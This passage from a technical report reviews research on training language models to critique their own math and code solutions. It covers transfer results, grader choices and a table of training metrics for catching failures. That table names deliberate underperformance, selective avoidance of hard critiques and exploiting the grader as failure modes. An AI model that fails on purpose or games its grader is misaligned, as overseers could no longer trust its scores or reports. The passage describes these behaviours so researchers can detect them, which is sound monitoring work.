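The format control that RISE lacked, a version that earns the critique reward for any readable verdict, would also be useful. Each version needs several runs with different random seeds. One full training run of *Stepwise Think-Critique* took about five days on 16 GPUs, so three runs each of four versions would take about 60 days on the same hardware. Most designers will have to make these comparisons with a smaller model or shorter runs.

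### Does learning to check improve solving?

In February 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether training a model to solve problems also improves its ability to judge solutions, and vice versa. They trained one copy of each model only to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions. Both copies trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size. The table shows average answer accuracy on six sets of problems, and verdict accuracy on a fixed set of solutions by another model.

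| Model | Answers: trained to solve | Answers: trained to judge | Verdicts: untrained | Verdicts: trained to solve | Verdicts: trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's verdicts, made the 3B model's worse and improved the 7B model's. On average, the models' answers were about equally accurate whether they were trained to solve problems or to judge answers, but there were large differences on some benchmarks. Training the 7B model to judge gave higher accuracy than training it to solve on MATH-500 (74.7% versus 70.9%), but lower accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 problems (11.7% versus 18.1%).

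The result is surprising, but the comparison favours training to judge in two ways. At each step, the model being trained to judge wrote solutions and then critiques of some of them, so it produced about twice as many rollouts as the model trained directly. Direct training also seems to have been a weak baseline on some tests. Pan and colleagues report that the same 7B model scored 73.8% on MATH-500 before this training, higher than the 70.9% it scored after Chen and colleagues trained it to solve problems. The two papers used different sampling settings, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. A table with the starting models' answer accuracy would have shown how much each kind of training added.

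Chen and colleagues also tested whether the models could recover from mistakes. They had GPT-4.1 insert errors into partial solutions to 1,545 problems, then asked each model to continue. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the untrained model, while training to solve made little difference. This result is better evidence of transfer than the averages, because the task requires the model to notice an error while solving a problem.

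The verdicts were also more useful for choosing among answers. When the 1.5B model trained to judge used its own verdicts in a vote over 32 attempts, accuracy rose by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and 1.4 on OlympiadBench, another set of competition problems. For the copy trained to solve, the same procedure lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MATH-500 and raised it by 0.2 on OlympiadBench.

These results make a critique reward more attractive, but they make it harder to test whether the mask works. Because the answer and the critique share parameters, a change in answer accuracy doesn't prove that the critique reward was applied to the answer's tokens.

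### What to log during training

Tests run after training can show that it failed, but often not when or why. The next table lists measurements to repeat during training, where possible on problems the model doesn't train on.

| What to log | Pattern to look for | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict accuracy and answer accuracy | The two stay almost equal | The model approves everything |
| Acceptance and detection rates | Detection nears 100% while acceptance nears zero | The model rejects everything |
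| Answers to problems the starting model reliably solved | They become short or absurd, and the model rejects them | The model fails on purpose |
| Share of readable verdicts on easy and hard problems | It falls on hard problems while verdict accuracy rises | The model avoids critiques it would get wrong |
| Detection rate on current answers and on a fixed set | It falls on both | The critic is getting worse |
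| Share of rejections that name a real fault | It falls while verdict accuracy stays the same | The reasons are getting worse |
| Grader's approval rate and true labels for a sample | Approvals rise but true accuracy doesn't | The model is exploiting the grader |
| Answer accuracy with and without critique training | The version with critique training falls behind | The critique updates are harming the answers |

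If the detection rate falls only on current answers, the critic may be as good as before, with subtler errors to find.

Some of these patterns are normal early in training. Pan and colleagues found that the verdict and answer rewards were nearly identical at first, because the model approved almost everything. They call this *free-riding*, since the verdict reward rises only because the answers improve. Later, the answers improved more slowly, the model began to reject some of them, and the verdict reward rose above the answer reward. A gap between the two rewards doesn't prove that the model has learned to judge, though, because a model that usually fails can also produce one by rejecting every answer.

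When a model revises its answers repeatedly, the same measurements are useful for each round. Wu and Raghunathan saw an untrained critic's scores rise from round to round while the solutions hardly improved, so a high score after many revisions was weak evidence of a better solution.

Estimating a detection rate to within five percentage points takes about 385 wrong answers. If the model solves 90% of the problems, collecting that many requires sampling about 3,850 answers, and more if many are attempts at the same problem. Frequent checks can use smaller samples to catch a sudden collapse, and a full measurement can run every few hundred steps.

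### Tasks other than mathematics and code

Most of these tests used mathematics or programming problems, where software can label thousands of answers. Critiques may help less elsewhere. Lu and colleagues compared nine kinds of task and found that verifier gains were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles. Gains were smaller on questions that depend on factual knowledge, because a model that doesn't know a fact usually can't check it either. *CritiCal* (2025) similarly found that reconsidering their stated confidence helped models more in mathematics than on factual questions. Neither result shows what a critique reward could achieve on factual questions, because the models were not trained with one for these tests.

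The best way to present an answer to a critic also varies by task. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) had models judge their own answers, either from the final response alone or with the full reasoning. For a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning, seeing the reasoning raised the judging score from 72.9 to 91.8 on AIME 2024 and from 84.4 to 95.7 on programming problems. It lowered the score from 81.6 to 72.3 on IFEval, where responses must follow precise instructions. The reasoning might include a plan to write exactly three bullet points, and the model would then approve a response that didn't contain them.

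This matters for any scheme that puts the answer and the critique in one output, because the model always has its reasoning in its context when it writes the critique. For tasks with strict format requirements, a designer should also test critiques written in a new prompt that contains only the request and the final response.

Some evidence suggests that the skill of judging transfers between tasks. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trained a model to judge actions in simulated household tasks. Of the models tested, it then had the highest average accuracy on MATH-500 (87.7%) and on a set of graduate-level science questions (53.4%). But its lead over one of the alternatives was only 1.2 points in mathematics and 0.5 in science, with margins of about a point. The tests also measured only answers, so they don't show whether the model became better at judging mathematics or science.

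Acceptance and detection rates have no clear meaning for essays, advice and other open-ended work until someone decides what counts as a wrong answer. People would have to label specific faults, such as a false claim or a missing requirement. The test could then measure how many of these faults the critiques find and how many nonexistent ones they report. High scores in mathematics can't replace these labels, because a model may have learned to check calculations without learning to notice unsupported claims.
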